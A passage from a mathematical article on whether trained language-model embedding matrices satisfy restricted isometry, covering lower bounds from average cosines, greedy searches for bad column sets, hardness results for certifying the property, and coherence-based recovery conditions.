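To prove this, pick a set $S$ of $k$ columns and let $x$ have the entry $1/\sqrt k$ at each of its positions, so that $\|x\| = 1$. Expanding the square gives

$$\|Ax\|^2 = \frac1k \sum_{i,j\in S}\langle a_i, a_j\rangle = 1 + (k-1)\,m_S,$$

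where $m_S$ is the average cosine inside $S$. Now draw $S$ at random. Every pair of columns is equally likely to land in it, so $m_S$ averages out to $m$ over all the possible sets. Some set must have $m_S \ge m$, and for that set $A$ multiplies the squared length of $x$ by at least $1 + (k-1)m$.

With $m = 0.1$ and $k = 20$ this gives $\delta_{20} \ge 1.9$, so some sum of 20 columns with equal weights has nearly three times the squared length that it would have if the columns were perpendicular. The average cosine is only 0.1, but the contributions of the 190 pairs add up instead of cancelling, and the lower bound grows linearly with $k$. Gershgorin's theorem gives the upper bound $\delta_k \le (k-1)\mu$, so $\delta_k$ lies between $k-1$ times the average cosine and $k-1$ times the maximum absolute cosine.

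The same set also limits $\alpha$. The eigenvalues for $s$ unit columns add up to $s$, and if one of them is at least $1 + (s-1)m_S$, the smallest is at most $1 - m_S$. For $0 < m < 1$ this means

$$\frac{\beta_s}{\alpha_s} \ge \frac{1+(s-1)m}{1-m}.$$

The table applies both bounds to average cosines from the previous section, with $s = 2k$.

| Embedding matrix | Average cosine | Fails $\delta_{2k} < 0.707$ from | Fails at every overall scale from |
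| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo, 125M parameters | above 0.9 | $k = 1$ | $k = 1$ |
| DistilBERT | 0.53 | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ |
| BERT base, uncased | 0.44 | $k = 2$ | $k = 4$ |
| GPT-2 small | 0.27 | $k = 2$ | $k = 7$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.0161 | $k = 23$ | $k = 148$ |

Failure begins no later than these points, since the average ignores the structure in the tail. For Llama, the close pairs cause failure much sooner.

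The averaging argument also works on any subset of the columns. The 99 unused tokens of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 have an average pairwise cosine of 0.78, so some set of 20 of them makes $\delta_{20}$ at least 14.8. Removing those tokens is not enough to satisfy the condition $\delta_{2k} < 0.707$, because the sample of 100 tokens that the model does use has an average cosine of 0.09, which violates it for every $k \geq 5$.

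If positive and negative cosines cancel in the plain average, the root mean square cosine $r$ can be used instead. For a set of $s$ columns with the average amount of overlap, the squared distances of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues from 1 add up to $s(s-1)r^2$. Some eigenvalue is therefore at least $r\sqrt{s-1}$ away from 1, so $\delta_s \ge r\sqrt{s-1}$. The Welch bound sets a minimum for $r$, which means that no matrix with 32,000 unit columns in 4,096 dimensions can satisfy $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt2$ for $k$ of 1,175 or more. Random columns have an $r$ close to this minimum, so they do about as well on this test as any matrix can.

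### Searching for bad sets of columns

Unlike the averages, a greedy search uses information about which columns are correlated. Even a crude search gives a valid lower bound on $\delta_s$ from each set it finds, because the eigenvalues of that set's small Gram matrix are easy to compute exactly.

To find a set that stretches, start with the closest pair. At each step, compute the top eigenvector $u$ of the current set's Gram matrix and the vector $Au$, and add the column with the largest absolute inner product with $Au$. If the current eigenvalue is $\lambda$ and that inner product is $b$, the new one is at least

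$$\tfrac12\left(\lambda + 1 + \sqrt{(\lambda-1)^2 + 4b^2}\right).$$

A greedy set can be poor because the search never undoes an early pick. One fix is to let the whole set change at each step. Each step computes $A^\top A u$ from the current weights $u$, keeps the $s$ largest entries in absolute value, and scales them to unit length. The search ends when the support stops changing. The squared length $\|Au\|^2$ never falls, because it is a convex function of $u$ and each step maximizes its linear approximation over $s$-sparse unit vectors. For 32,000 columns in 4,096 dimensions, a step takes about $2.6 \times 10^8$ multiply-adds, some 16,000 times fewer than computing the full Gram matrix, so it is practical to start the search from every token in the vocabulary.

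Finding a set that shrinks some vector is a different problem, since it means finding columns that nearly cancel. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a natural tool. Choose a column $a_j$ and let the algorithm approximate it with $s - 1$ other columns. If the coefficients are $c$ and the leftover has length $\rho$, the vector with 1 at position $j$ and $-c$ at the chosen positions shows that

$$\alpha_s \le \frac{\rho^2}{1 + \|c\|^2}.$$

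For a pair with cosine 0.9 this gives 0.105, against a true value of 0.1.

Variants of the same word are a good place to start looking for failures in a vocabulary. Suppose that six variants ("cat", "Cat", "cats" and so on) all have cosines of 0.5 with one another. Their Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of 3.5 and five of 0.5, so $\delta_6 \ge 2.5$. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is 7, which rules out $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt2$ at $k = 3$ for every overall scale. Checking pairs alone would miss this failure, because every cosine is well below 0.707.

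If the search finds no bad set, the analyst has learned very little, because the search covers a negligible share of the roughly $3 \times 10^{38}$ sets of ten columns among 32,000. It is sensible to run the same search on a random matrix of the same shape, and to record which tokens make up each bad set. If they are all unused tokens, that is a reason to remove their columns from the matrix, but a bad set of common words reflects the model's vocabulary.

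### What researchers have said about trained embeddings

Two papers conclude, without computing $\delta_k$, that trained word vectors can't satisfy restricted isometry. The earlier one, *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* (Arora, Khodak and colleagues, 2018), treats the sum of a document's word vectors as a measurement of its word counts, and proves its main theorem for random vectors. It argues that trained vectors such as GloVe violate both restricted isometry and incoherence essentially by definition, because they are meant to give similar words similar vectors, so synonyms have large inner products. Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson reach the same conclusion about pretrained embeddings, citing their high coherence, and call closing the gap between their own theorems and such embeddings an interesting research direction.

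The argument gets the direction of the effect right but does not give its size. Synonyms at a cosine of 0.5 give $\delta_2 = 0.5$, which is compatible with the sharp theorem at $k = 1$. The argument gets stronger quickly as $k$ grows, and at $k = 2$ four related words with an average cosine of 0.24 already break the condition. Given the tails measured in the previous section, the conclusion holds for most of the models there from $k = 2$. Guha writes that training largely preserves the near-perpendicular arrangement that embeddings have at random initialisation. That is a fair description of most of the cosines in the low-overlap models, but restricted isometry covers all sets of columns, so a few families of related words are enough to violate it.

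Arora and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that basis pursuit recovers the words of a document better with trained vectors than with random ones. A later section covers this experiment. Their paper therefore contains the best evidence that a matrix can fail the restricted isometry condition and still allow recovery.

Searches of the preprint literature found no published estimate of $\delta_k$, not even a lower bound, for a transformer's embedding, unembedding or feature dictionary. Papers about transformers that use the property assume it or build it in. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) uses it in a proof, but for a matrix of random signs that exists by known theorems, not for a trained matrix. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) makes a stronger assumption. One of its proofs assumes that the matrix of a prompt's input vectors has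 the property, up to a constant factor, at order $2k$, where $k$ is roughly the number of positions that each attention head attends to. If those vectors are plain token embeddings, a prompt that repeats a token gives the matrix two identical columns, and the assumption fails whatever the constant.

### Failures that do no harm

Take three columns in three dimensions,

$$a_1 = (1,0,0),\quad a_2 \approx (0.9,\,0.436,\,0),\quad a_3 = (0,0,1).$$

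The first two columns have a cosine of 0.9, so $\delta_2 = 0.9$ and the matrix fails the sharp condition at $k = 1$. But the columns are linearly independent, so $h$ determines every $x$, sparse or not, and basis pursuit always recovers it.

This failure depends on the choice of coordinates. As the first section noted, multiplying $A$ on the left by an invertible matrix $U$ doesn't change its null space, so it doesn't change what noiseless basis pursuit can recover. But it can change $\delta$. Cahill, Chen and Wang (2015), in *The gap between the null space property and the restricted isometry property*, point out that one can always choose a $U$ that makes two nearly perpendicular columns nearly parallel. Left multiplication can also produce restricted isometry. *Learning Trees of ℓ0-Minimization Problems* (2023) proves restricted isometry for a matrix only after multiplying it on the left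 by a correcting matrix $T$, then discards $T$ because it doesn't affect recovery by basis pursuit.

A refutation thus applies only to $A$ in its present coordinates, and another matrix with the same null space may still have the property. Even if none does, sparse recovery can still succeed. Cahill and colleagues construct matrices on which basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse vector, although no matrix with the same null space satisfies $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt2$. Their construction needs $k$ above 640 and correspondingly many rows, so it proves that such matrices exist but doesn't settle any practical case.

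With noise, coordinates do matter. Suppose that $A = UB$, where $B$ has a small $\delta_{2k}$, and that $h$ contains an error of length at most $\varepsilon$. Cahill and colleagues' proof passes from $A$ to $B$ by applying $U^{-1}$, which can lengthen the error to $\varepsilon/\lambda(U)$, where $\lambda(U)$ is the smallest singular value of $U$. The bound for $B$ then applies with this larger error. It holds for basis pursuit run directly on $A$, so the analyst benefits without knowing $U$. If $U$ is unknown, a cruder bound can be stated in terms of $A$ alone. When $A$ has equal singular values, the cruder bound is weaker by a factor of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, about 20 for $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 10$.

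Shrinking an axis is the harmful case because it makes recovery sensitive to noise. Suppose we take the three vectors in the plane at 120° and shrink the vertical axis to a tenth. Now $a_2$ and $a_3$ have a cosine of 0.94, and $\delta_2$ is 0.994 instead of 0.5. Without noise, basis pursuit still recovers every 1-sparse vector. But the measurements of $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ are now 0.17 apart instead of 1.73, so an error of 0.09, rather than 0.87, can make them indistinguishable to any decoder.

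Of these causes, a shared mean can be corrected with the least noise amplification. In the previous section's model, every embedding is $\sqrt\rho\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,v_j$, where $c$ is a unit vector common to all tokens. The correction shrinks the component along $c$, which doesn't amplify errors. The columns then need scaling up by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ to have unit length, so the noise grows by at most that factor, a 17% increase for $\rho = 0.27$, as in GPT-2 small. This nearly eliminates the shared direction's contribution to $\delta_{20}$, which is at least 5.1 in the raw matrix.

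The analyst can even remove $c$ entirely by projecting it out of both the columns and $h$. Unlike subtracting the mean vector from every column, this is valid whatever the entries of $x$ add up to, and it loses only one of the $d$ measurements. Large values of $\delta$ that come from an average cosine are therefore often the least worrying, and it is worth recomputing $\delta$ with the shared direction projected out before drawing conclusions from them. The close pairs and families will usually remain after the projection.

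Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson study products $XR$, where $X$ is fixed and $R$ is random. They show that, after a correction for overall scale, $XR$ has restricted isometry with high probability if the stable rank of $X$ is at least a constant times $k\log(N/k)$. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If one axis carries 27% of the total squared length, the stable rank is at most 3.7, which is too low to meet this condition for any useful $k$. However, if $X$ is invertible, $XR$ has the same null space as $R$, so noiseless basis pursuit works exactly as well with $XR$ as with $R$.

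This suggests reporting $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ separately, not just $\delta_s$. A large $\beta_s$ means that some sparse sums are unusually long, which by itself loses no information. A small $\alpha_s$ means that two different sparse vectors have nearly the same measurement. Two unit columns with cosine $c$, for example, are $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart, which is 0.77 at $c = 0.7$ and 0.45 at $c = 0.9$. Whether that is far enough to tell them apart depends on the noise, which in a network includes any part of the activation that isn't a sparse sum of the chosen columns.

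To show that recovery itself fails, an analyst needs a vector in the null space with at least half of its absolute sum on $k$ entries. The analyst can start from a set with a small $\alpha_{2k}$, take the eigenvector that belongs to the small eigenvalue, and let $x$ consist of its $k$ largest entries. The remaining entries, with their signs flipped, form a second vector with almost the same measurement as $x$ and a smaller absolute sum. The analyst then runs basis pursuit on $h = Ax$. If it returns any vector other than $x$, the difference between the two lies in the null space and violates the null space property, which no left multiplication can repair. If it returns $x$, the second vector needed too large a correction to match $h$ exactly, and the search has found only a pair of sparse vectors that noise can confuse.

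## Why restricted isometry is hard to certify

A proof that a matrix satisfies restricted isometry has to cover every set of columns of a given size, although one bad set is enough to disprove it. For 2-sparse vectors, the familiar recovery condition $\delta_{2k} < 0.707$ is a bound on $\delta_4$, and 32,000 columns contain about $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ sets of four. Finding the extreme eigenvalues of one $4 \times 4$ Gram matrix takes perhaps 100 operations, so a processor doing $10^{13}$ operations a second would need five days to check them all, or three and a half years for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

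A stricter bound on the restricted isometry constant can guarantee recovery using smaller sets of columns. Weed (2018), in *Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, notes that Cai and Zhang also proved that $\delta_k < \tfrac13$ is enough for basis pursuit to recover every $k$-sparse vector. Checking this condition involves only sets of $k$ columns, not $2k$, but the amount of computation still becomes very large even for small $k$.

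| Columns per set | Number of sets, $N = 32{,}000$ | Time at 100 operations per set | $k$ proved if every set passes at ⅓ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $5.5 \times 10^{12}$ | 1 minute | 3 |
| 4 | $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 5 days | 4 |
| 5 | $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 90 years | 5 |
| 6 | $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 470,000 years | 6 |

Tillmann and Pfetsch point out that the problem is technically polynomial for any fixed $k$, because the number of $k$-column submatrices to check grows only as a power of $N$. But checking them all is still impractical when the power is 10 or 20. Researchers have therefore looked for a method that avoids the enumeration, and most of their results suggest that none exists.

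### The worst case

Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that no fast algorithm can test every matrix for restricted isometry unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Computer scientists widely believe that P ≠ NP, but this is unproven. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some $k$ columns of a $d \times N$ integer matrix $B$ are linearly dependent, which was already known to be NP-hard, and turns it into a question about restricted isometry in four steps.

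1. Divide $B$ by a number $C$ so large that the result, $A$, lengthens no vector. The upper inequality in the definition of $\delta_k$ then holds automatically, and the same sets of columns are dependent as before.
2. Suppose some $k$ columns are dependent. Then $A$ maps a nonzero $k$-sparse vector to zero, and $\delta_k$ is at least 1.
3. Suppose no $k$ columns are dependent. The Gram matrix of any $k$ columns of $B$ has a positive determinant, and since its entries are integers, the determinant is at least 1. The determinant is also the product of $k$ eigenvalues, none larger than $kdP^2$, where $P$ is the largest absolute entry of $B$. So the smallest eigenvalue is at least $1/(kdP^2)^{k-1}$. Dividing by $C^2$ gives a positive lower bound $\varepsilon$ for $A$.
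4. Test whether $\delta_k \le 1 - \varepsilon$. A "yes" means that no $k$ columns are dependent, and a "no" means that some are.

The proof's weakness is that $\varepsilon$ is tiny. For a $10 \times 20$ matrix of single-digit integers and $k = 5$, the test in step 4 is at $\delta = 1 - 2 \times 10^{-19}$. Recovery theorems need $\delta$ below about 0.7, so they don't cover a matrix that only just passes this test. The proof shows that deciding restricted isometry exactly is hard, but not that it is hard at the values of $\delta$ needed for recovery.

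Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that the dependence problem itself is hard by encoding cliques, groups of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. Each edge becomes a column of the matrix. Some rows record which two vertices the edge joins, and the remaining rows hold powers of very large numbers, which prevent accidental dependencies. The smallest dependent set then has $k(k-1)/2$ columns exactly when the graph contains a clique of $k$ vertices, and deciding whether a graph contains such a clique is NP-complete.

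Tillmann and Pfetsch's result on the null space property has the same limitation as their result on $\delta$. The property bounds the largest share of a nonzero null vector's absolute sum that $k$ entries can hold. This share reaches 1 exactly when some nonzero null vector is $k$-sparse, so deciding whether it is below 1 is as hard as finding $k$ linearly dependent columns. Basis pursuit needs the share to be below ½, and Tillmann and Pfetsch left open how hard that is to decide.

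### Approximate answers

In practice, an analyst could accept a test that passes good matrices, fails very bad ones, and may do either with those in between. Weed proved that even this problem is NP-hard. For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there are constants $\lambda_1, \lambda_2 > 1$ such that, assuming only P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish matrices with $\delta_k \le \delta$ from matrices with $\delta_{k/\lambda_1} > \lambda_2\delta$.

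The proof encodes a puzzle in which each clause names up to three variables, exactly one of which must be true. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles with a perfect solution from puzzles in which every attempt fails at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. Weed builds a matrix in which the sparse vectors that shrink most correspond to attempted solutions, and each failed clause makes the matrix's output for such a vector slightly longer. If the puzzle has a perfect solution, some sparse vector therefore shrinks more, by a fixed margin, than any sparse vector can when every attempt fails that fraction of the clauses. The hardness comes entirely from the lower inequality, which keeps different sparse vectors apart.

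The theorem doesn't specify the constants, except that they exceed 1. It rules out estimating $\delta_k$ to arbitrary accuracy, but estimating it to within a factor of two might still be feasible.

Natarajan and Wu (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property*, close that loophole under a stronger assumption. Under that assumption, for any constant $C$, however large, and any $\delta$, however small, no fast algorithm can distinguish a matrix that satisfies the property at sparsity $k$ with constant $\delta$ from one that fails even the much weaker requirement of sparsity $k/C$ and constant $1 - \delta$.

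The assumption is the small-set expansion hypothesis, which concerns graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges. The expansion of a set of vertices is the fraction of its edges that lead out of the set. The hypothesis is that it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph containing a small set with expansion near 0 from a graph in which every small set has expansion near 1.

Natarajan and Wu construct a matrix $M$ from the graph. For the vector with ones on a set $S$ and zeros elsewhere, $M$ multiplies the squared length by exactly the expansion of $S$. A small set with few edges leaving it therefore gives a sparse vector that $M$ nearly sends to zero. The converse is harder to prove because restricted isometry covers all sparse vectors, not only those made of zeros and ones. They show that if $M$ multiplies the squared length of some sparse vector by $\lambda$, the positions where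 its entries exceed a suitable cut-off in absolute value form a small set with expansion at most $\sqrt{\lambda(2-\lambda)}$. If every small set has an expansion of at least 0.99, for example, $\lambda$ must be at least about 0.86.

### Matrices that look random

Worst-case results are weak evidence about a trained embedding, which is unlikely to encode a logic puzzle. Average-case results are more relevant. They concern a certifier that approves most random matrices but never approves one that lacks the restricted isometry property.

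Koiran and Zouzias (2011), in *On the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property*, gave the first evidence that such certifiers must be slow, using assumptions about how hard it is to find dense parts of random graphs. In *Hidden Cliques and the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012), they used a better-established assumption, that no fast algorithm can certify, for most random graphs on $n$ vertices, that there is no clique of size $n^{1/2 - \epsilon}$. Such graphs have no clique much larger than $2\log_2 n$.

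Their reduction gives each vertex a column. Two columns have a cosine of $0.3/\sqrt n$ if an edge joins their vertices and $-0.3/\sqrt n$ if not. Such columns exist for most random graphs. In a clique of $k$ vertices all the cosines are positive, so they add up as in the averaging argument of the previous section, and $\delta_k \ge 0.3(k-1)/\sqrt n$. Without a clique the signs mostly cancel, and $\delta_k$ is only of order $\sqrt{k\log(n/k)/n}$. An algorithm that could tell these two values apart would certify that the graph has no clique, so no fast algorithm approximates $\delta_k$ to within any constant factor. But both values shrink to zero as $n$ grows, and Koiran and Zouzias acknowledge that an algorithm might still separate very small constants from those above, say, 0.1.

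*Average-case hardness of RIP certification* (Wang, Berthet and Plan, 2016) studies the random matrices used in compressed sensing. These matrices have the restricted isometry property once $d$ reaches about $k\log N/\delta^2$, and computing their mutual coherence certifies it once $d$ is at least of order $k^2\log N/\delta^2$. Assuming that no fast algorithm can detect a small, unusually dense group of vertices hidden in a random graph, the paper shows that, for any $\alpha < 1$, no fast certifier works throughout the range where $d$ is of order $k^{1+\alpha}\log N/\delta^2$. Coherence is therefore close to the best possible. The assumption is weaker than the usual one about hidden cliques, because it would still hold if someone found a fast algorithm that exploits some special feature of cliques. However, $\delta$ again tends to zero in the paper's hard cases.

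*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) gives the result for the constants that matter in recovery. It compares an ordinary Gaussian matrix with a tampered one, made by picking a hidden sparse vector at random and removing most of each row's component along it. The tampered matrix sends that vector nearly to zero, so it fails restricted isometry. A certifier has to reject the tampered matrices and accept most of the ordinary ones, so it can tell the two kinds apart.

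For a hidden vector with around $s$ nonzero entries, Ding and colleagues prove that no polynomial in the matrix entries can reliably separate matrices with the vector from those without it unless the polynomial's degree is at least of order $s^2/d$. Many standard methods, including those that threshold the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the data, amount to such polynomials. Extending the result to all algorithms relies on a conjecture that, for natural problems of this type, if polynomials of degree $D$ fail, then no successful algorithm runs much faster than $N^D$. Ding and colleagues state this conjecture only informally, and they point out that their result about polynomials does not depend on it.

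If the conjecture holds here, certifying $\delta_s$ takes time about $N^{s^2/d}$, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. This is fast when $s$ is below $\sqrt d$ but close to exponential in $d$ when $s$ is near $d/\log N$. For $s$ between these values, a random matrix almost certainly has the restricted isometry property, but no known fast method can prove it.

A small calculation shows why $\sqrt d$ is the turning point. Suppose that $m$ unit columns, after suitable sign changes, add up to zero and have equal pairwise cosines. Those cosines must then have size $1/(m-1)$. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random columns have a standard deviation of 1/64, and the largest among 32,000 columns is about 0.095. For $m = 8$, the dependent columns have cosines of size 0.14, which is above that maximum. For $m = \sqrt d = 64$, the size is 1/63, about one standard deviation, and only 2,016 of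 the 512 million pairs are affected. A histogram of cosines would not reveal these pairs, although the matrix sends a 64-sparse vector to zero. A learned matrix whose cosines look random may therefore still hide a dependent set of this size.

### How far the known certifiers reach

The running time in Ding and colleagues' lower bound matches an algorithm that already existed. Koiran and Zouzias call it the "lazy algorithm", and it rests on one inequality. For unit columns and $s \ge m$,

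$$\delta_s \le \frac{s-1}{m-1}\,\delta_m .$$

To prove the inequality, we take a vector $x$ with $s$ nonzero entries. The change in its squared length is a sum of terms $2x_ix_j\langle a_i,a_j\rangle$ over pairs. We write the same sum for the pairs within each subset of $m$ positions in the support, then add these sums. Each pair occurs in $\binom{s-2}{m-2}$ subsets and each $x_i^2$ in $\binom{s-1}{m-1}$, and the second count divided by the first is $(s-1)/(m-1)$. For $m = 2$, the inequality is the familiar bound $\delta_s \le (s-1)\mu$.

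An analyst can compute $\delta_m$ exactly for a small $m$ and use it to bound the constant for larger sets. On random matrices, this certifies a larger $s$ than coherence does because $\delta_m$ grows only like $\sqrt m$, so the certified $s$ also grows like $\sqrt m$. Doubling the certified sparsity therefore requires quadrupling $m$, and the number of sets to check is roughly $N^m$.

For 32,000 random columns in 4,096 dimensions, the gain is small. By a Gaussian tail estimate, the largest eigenvalue over all sets of four columns should put $\delta_4$ at about 0.17. Then $\delta_{12} \le \tfrac{11}{3} \times 0.17 \approx 0.62$, which is below 0.707 and so certifies $k = 6$. The coherence theorem certifies $k = 5$ in under a second, so five days of computation add only one active feature to the guarantee. Using other orders in Cai and Zhang's theorem might add another.

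Probability theory gives a higher $k$ for random matrices. Standard bounds on the singular values of Gaussian matrices, with a union bound over all sets of 26 columns, show that nearly every $4{,}096 \times 32{,}000$ Gaussian matrix satisfies $\delta_{26} < 0.707$ at the best overall scale, which covers $k = 13$. This doesn't certify any particular matrix, because it relies on how the matrix was drawn. The $k$ that convex relaxations can certify, covered in the next section, also stays within a constant factor of $\sqrt d$ when $N$ is at least $2d$.

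### Building a matrix with a proof attached

A fast certifier would also solve the problem of constructing good matrices, because one could draw random matrices until one passed the test. If two thirds of random matrices pass, this takes one and a half draws on average. The difficulty of certifying a matrix is therefore related to the difficulty of constructing a good one explicitly.

Most explicit constructions arrange columns with low coherence and then apply $\delta_k \le (k-1)\mu$. Since $\mu$ can't fall much below $1/\sqrt d$, this guarantees restricted isometry only for $k$ up to order $\sqrt d$, a limit called the square-root bottleneck. Bourgain, Dilworth, Ford, Konyagin and Kutzarova exceeded this limit in 2011 with tools from additive combinatorics, the study of sums within sets of numbers. According to Koiran and Zouzias, the 2011 matrices reach $k = d^{1/2+\epsilon_0}$ for an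 unspecified constant $\epsilon_0 > 0$. However, they have only $d^{1+\epsilon_0}$ columns. Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson add that the entries are complex numbers, which is another difference from a network's weights.

Wang and colleagues mention a second construction beyond $\sqrt d$, by Bandeira, Mixon and Moreira, but its proof depends on an unproved conjecture in number theory. Progress may be slow because in 2018 Gamarnik linked explicitly constructing such matrices to a question in extremal combinatorics that, according to Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson, had been open for decades.

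A failure to prove restricted isometry at large $k$ therefore doesn't count against a learned matrix in particular, because no one can prove it for matrices designed to have the property either, except by relying on randomness. Requiring such a proof before trusting a feature dictionary would mean rejecting almost every matrix, including random ones that work well.

### What hardness leaves open for a learned matrix

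Refuting the property may still be easy, as it was for the trained embeddings in the previous section, because a bad set of columns is a short proof of failure. Tillmann and Pfetsch showed that deciding whether $\delta_k < 1$ is coNP-complete, so if every matrix that passes had a short, checkable proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The difficulty therefore lies in certifying matrices for which a search finds no bad set.

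Certification is often feasible for small $k$ too. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out using coherence to verify the property at low sparsity. Certification is also easier if the columns fall into groups that are exactly perpendicular to one another, because $\delta_k$ for the whole matrix is then the largest $\delta_k$ of any group, a fact that Koiran and Zouzias use in their reductions. With 512 groups of 64 columns, an analyst would check about $3 \times 10^8$ sets of four, which takes a fraction of a second, instead of the $5 \times 10^{16}$ in the whole matrix. Trained embeddings don't split this cleanly, but the example shows that size alone doesn't make a matrix hard to certify.

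The theorems are also asymptotic, so they may have little bearing on a matrix of ordinary size. In one of Koiran and Zouzias's results, the algorithm has to distinguish $\delta \le n^{-1/4}$ from $\delta \ge n^{-1/6}/4$, and the second threshold exceeds the first only when $n$ is above about 17 million. With $d = 4{,}096$ and sets of 26 columns, the quantity $s^2/d$ in Ding and colleagues' bound is about 0.17, too small to imply any real difficulty. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a practical certifier that proves $k = 13$ for a matrix of this shape, although neither coherence nor the lazy algorithm comes close to that value.

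## Certificates that use more than the worst pair of columns

Several practical tests fall between mutual coherence, which a single pair of nearly parallel columns can make too large to be useful, and restricted isometry, which is hard to certify. They use more of the Gram matrix or work directly on the null space. In exchange, some cover less, such as a single support, one decoder, or most supports instead of all.

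### Cumulative coherence

Tropp's cumulative coherence, also known as the Babel function, is the largest total overlap between one column and $m$ others:

$$\mu_1(m) = \max_i \; \max_{|\Lambda| = m,\; i \notin \Lambda} \; \sum_{j \in \Lambda} |\langle a_i, a_j\rangle| .$$

It costs almost nothing beyond the computation of $\mu$. While computing the Gram matrix in blocks, the analyst keeps a sorted list of each column's largest absolute cosines, perhaps 50 per column. The sum of the first $m$ entries on a list is that column's total, and the largest total over all columns is $\mu_1(m)$. Both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every $k$-sparse vector if

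$$\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1 .$$

If all cosines have the same size, the cumulative test reduces to the coherence theorem. It improves on that theorem when each column has only a few large cosines. In Tropp's example, the columns form an infinite sequence and the cosine between columns $i$ and $j$ is $(1/5)^{|i-j|}$. The coherence is 0.2, which guarantees $k = 2$, but the cosines between one column and any $k$ others sum to less than ½, so the cumulative test passes at every $k$. For 32,000 random columns in 4,096 dimensions, a union bound over all sets shows that $\mu_1(6) + \mu_1(7)$ is below 0.98 for nearly every draw. Cumulative coherence therefore certifies at least $k = 7$, while coherence certifies 5.

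This test doesn't help with trained embeddings. When $k \ge 2$, its left-hand side is at least $2\mu$, so the test always fails once $\mu$ reaches ½. All eight embedding matrices in *LLaCO* have a coherence of at least ½.

The $\sqrt d$ ceiling also remains. *Signal Recovery under Cumulative Coherence* (2018) credits Schnass and Vandergheynst with the result that $\mu_1(m)$ is at least $m$ times the Welch bound for $m$ up to about $\sqrt N$. Special structure can raise the guarantee by a constant factor. For two orthonormal bases side by side, Tropp's condition is $k < 0.914/\mu$, which guarantees 58 active columns for the identity beside a Hadamard matrix at $d = 4{,}096$, compared with 32 from the coherence theorem.

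Activations are rarely exact sparse sums, and Tropp also bounds the error of orthogonal matching pursuit for inexact sums. If $\mu_1(k) \le \tfrac13$, then for any $h$, the error after $k$ picks is at most $\sqrt{1+6k}$ times the error of the best approximation by $k$ columns. For $k = 4$ the factor is 5.

### The exact recovery condition for one support

Tropp derived the cumulative test from a sharper condition on one support $S$. Take a column $a_j$ outside $S$, and find the combination of the columns in $S$ that comes closest to it. The exact recovery condition requires the absolute coefficients of that combination to add up to less than 1, for every outside column:

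$$\max_{j \notin S} \|A_S^{+} a_j\|_1 < 1, \qquad A_S^{+} = (A_S^\top A_S)^{-1} A_S^\top ,$$

where $A_S$ consists of the columns in $S$, which must be linearly independent. If the condition holds, both decoders recover every vector supported on $S$, whatever the signs and sizes of its entries.

The proof for orthogonal matching pursuit uses the fact that the residual $r$ is always a combination of the columns in $S$. Its inner product with $a_j$ therefore equals $\sum_i c_i \langle a_i, r\rangle$, where the $c_i$ are the coefficients above. If the absolute values of the $c_i$ add up to less than 1, this inner product is smaller in absolute value than the largest $|\langle a_i, r\rangle|$ with $i$ in $S$, so the algorithm picks a column from $S$.

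For basis pursuit, suppose that another vector $z$ gives the same $h$. Because $h$ lies in the span of $S$, projecting every column that $z$ uses onto that span leaves $h$ unchanged. The projection replaces each column outside $S$ with a combination of columns in $S$ whose coefficients have a smaller absolute sum than the coefficient they replace. Adding up the coefficients on each column of $S$ gives $x$, so $x$ has a smaller absolute sum than $z$.

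Testing one support of 20 columns among 32,000 in 4,096 dimensions takes about $2.6 \times 10^9$ multiply-adds. A graphics processor that sustains $10^{13}$ multiply-adds a second could check nearly 4,000 supports a second, so an analyst can test the supports that a model produces in practice, such as the sets of tokens in actual sentences.

A bound that uses only cosines takes even less computation. Let $e$ be the largest total overlap of a column in $S$ with the rest of $S$, and $f$ the largest total overlap of an outside column with $S$. Expanding the inverse of the Gram matrix as a power series shows that the quantity in the condition is at most $f/(1-e)$. Tropp's cumulative test replaces $e$ by $\mu_1(k-1)$ and $f$ by $\mu_1(k)$, so it counts the worst column twice, even when no single support attains both values.

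### One close pair, worked through

Suppose that one pair of columns has cosine 0.8 and all other cosines are at most 0.015 in size. (By Guha's fit, an optimiser could get 32,000 columns that close to perpendicular at a width of about 8,000.) Coherence guarantees only $k = 1$, since $\tfrac12(1 + 1/0.8) = 1.125$. Cumulative coherence also guarantees only $k = 1$, because $k = 2$ would require $\mu_1(1) + \mu_1(2) < 1$, and the sum is at least $0.8 + 0.8$. The exact recovery condition depends on how many members of the pair the support contains.

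**One member.** The other member is outside $S$ and resembles a column inside it. The bound is

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.015(k-1)}{1 - 0.015(k-1)},$$

which is $0.89/0.91 \approx 0.98$ at $k = 7$ and 1.01 at $k = 8$. The condition therefore holds for every such support of up to 7 columns.

If the support contains neither member of the pair, all the relevant cosines are at most 0.015, so the bound is $0.015k/(1 - 0.015(k-1))$. This stays below 1 up to $k = 33$, the same limit as without the pair.

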